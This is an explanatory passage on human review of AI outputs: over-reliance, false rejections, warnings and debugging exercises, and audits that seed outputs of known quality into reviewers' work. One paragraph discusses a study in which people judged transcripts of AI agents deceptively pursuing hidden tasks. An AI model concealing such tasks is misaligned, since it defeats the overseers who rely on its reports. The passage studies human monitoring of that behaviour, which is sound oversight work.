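Many organisations worry more about over-reliance than about false rejections, and the measures they take against over-reliance can increase false rejections. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, hoped that practice at finding an AI's faults would teach people when to trust it. Their 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, while an AI gave them advice and highlighted words in the reviews. Before the main task, some did a "debugging" exercise, in which they examined eight pieces of advice, corrected the highlights and learned whether the advice was right. The exercise made people underestimate the AI and rely on it less, but it did not make their reliance more appropriate.

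The design of the practice exercise may explain this. The AI was right on half of the practice items but on 80% of the main ones. Unaided people do little better than chance on such reviews. If their errors are unrelated to the AI's, an AI with 50% accuracy would be right in about half of its disagreements with them, and one with 80% accuracy would be right in about 79%. Participants who judged the AI by the practice items therefore had good reason to overrule it, but that reason didn't apply to the main task. A better exercise would include errors at their normal rate, or clearly tell people that it contains far more of them than usual.

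Reminders that AI makes mistakes take less effort than training. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which people classified images of fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time reduced how often they followed its wrong suggestions more than telling them it was right 80% of the time, as we would expect from the framing effect in the beef experiment. A general warning about errors and bias also gave some protection, but people who used the AI after a warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

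A warning that applies equally to every output doesn't show which ones are wrong. It can raise sensitivity only by making people look harder, which was easy here because people could classify the samples well on their own. Where checking is difficult, the warning is more likely to make people reject more outputs, both correct and incorrect. Vicente and Matute describe experiments by Kim and Song that are consistent with this. People who were told an AI's accuracy, in either wording, were less likely to accept its recommendations than people who weren't told.

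Reassuring people about the AI may do little to stop them underusing it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that their participants underused the AI's probabilities mainly because they were overconfident in their own research. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their doubts about the AI would have added only 0.1. By contrast, radiologists in an earlier study gave the AI too little weight and showed no sign of overconfidence. An organisation should therefore find out which problem its reviewers have before choosing a remedy.

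### Auditing reviewers with outputs known to be correct

An organisation can measure how often reviewers make false rejections by adding outputs of known quality to the reviewers' ordinary work without labelling them. The added outputs have to include correct ones, because a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of wrong outputs. Some safety exercises have this flaw, since they plant only wrong outputs to test whether people notice.

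Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 outputs a month, of which 50 are wrong. An auditor adds 40 outputs known to be correct and 10 known to be wrong. The share of wrong outputs rises only from 5% to 5.7%, so the reviewer has little reason to become more suspicious. After six months, the auditor has added 240 correct outputs and 60 wrong ones. If the reviewer has rejected 24 of the correct ones and 48 of the wrong ones, the estimated false-rejection rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a margin of about 10. One month's results would be too imprecise to judge a single reviewer, but an organisation could combine several reviewers' results to judge a review design.

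The correct outputs used in an audit have to be as hard to recognise as those in real work. If the auditor picks outputs that reviewers accepted and that later proved right, the audit will contain only correct outputs that look correct and will understate the false-rejection rate. It is better to use outputs that experts have checked without knowing the reviewers' decisions, or cases where the truth became known whatever the reviewers decided. Some should look odd but be right, like the BlackBerry emissions figure that most workers rejected.

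Known-correct items in an audit are meant to stop reviewers from rejecting everything, but they can easily be mislabelled or recognisable for the wrong reasons. Xu and colleagues included harmless transcripts among their deception transcripts partly for the same purpose, to stop participants from answering "suspicious" every time. In one set, they counted a transcript as harmless if the AI agent had not completed its hidden task, so a participant who rightly suspected an agent that tried and failed could be marked wrong. In another set, a different model wrote most of each harmless conversation, so participants might have learned to recognise its style instead of judging the behaviour. About two thirds of all the transcripts were deceptive, so participants' readiness to call them suspicious may not carry over to work where deception is rare.

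Even a carefully made answer key needs rechecking. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from faulty or ambiguous labels. A reviewer who rejected Sol's answer in those cases would have received credit for catching an error that may not have existed.

Reviewers should find out afterwards which of their decisions were right. Items known to be correct can provide the kind of feedback that the doctor in De Véricourt and Gurkan's model lacked about her untested patients. The feedback should include correct and wrong outputs in realistic proportions, so that it doesn't repeat the mistake of the debugging exercise.

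The organisation can use the same items to test a new review design, by assigning reviewers at random to the old or new design and comparing both error rates. Suppose the old design has a false-rejection rate of 10% and a detection rate of 80%, and the new one halves the false-rejection rate to 5%. If the detection rate falls to 68%, sensitivity is unchanged and reviewers have only become more lenient. If it stays well above 68%, they have become better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.
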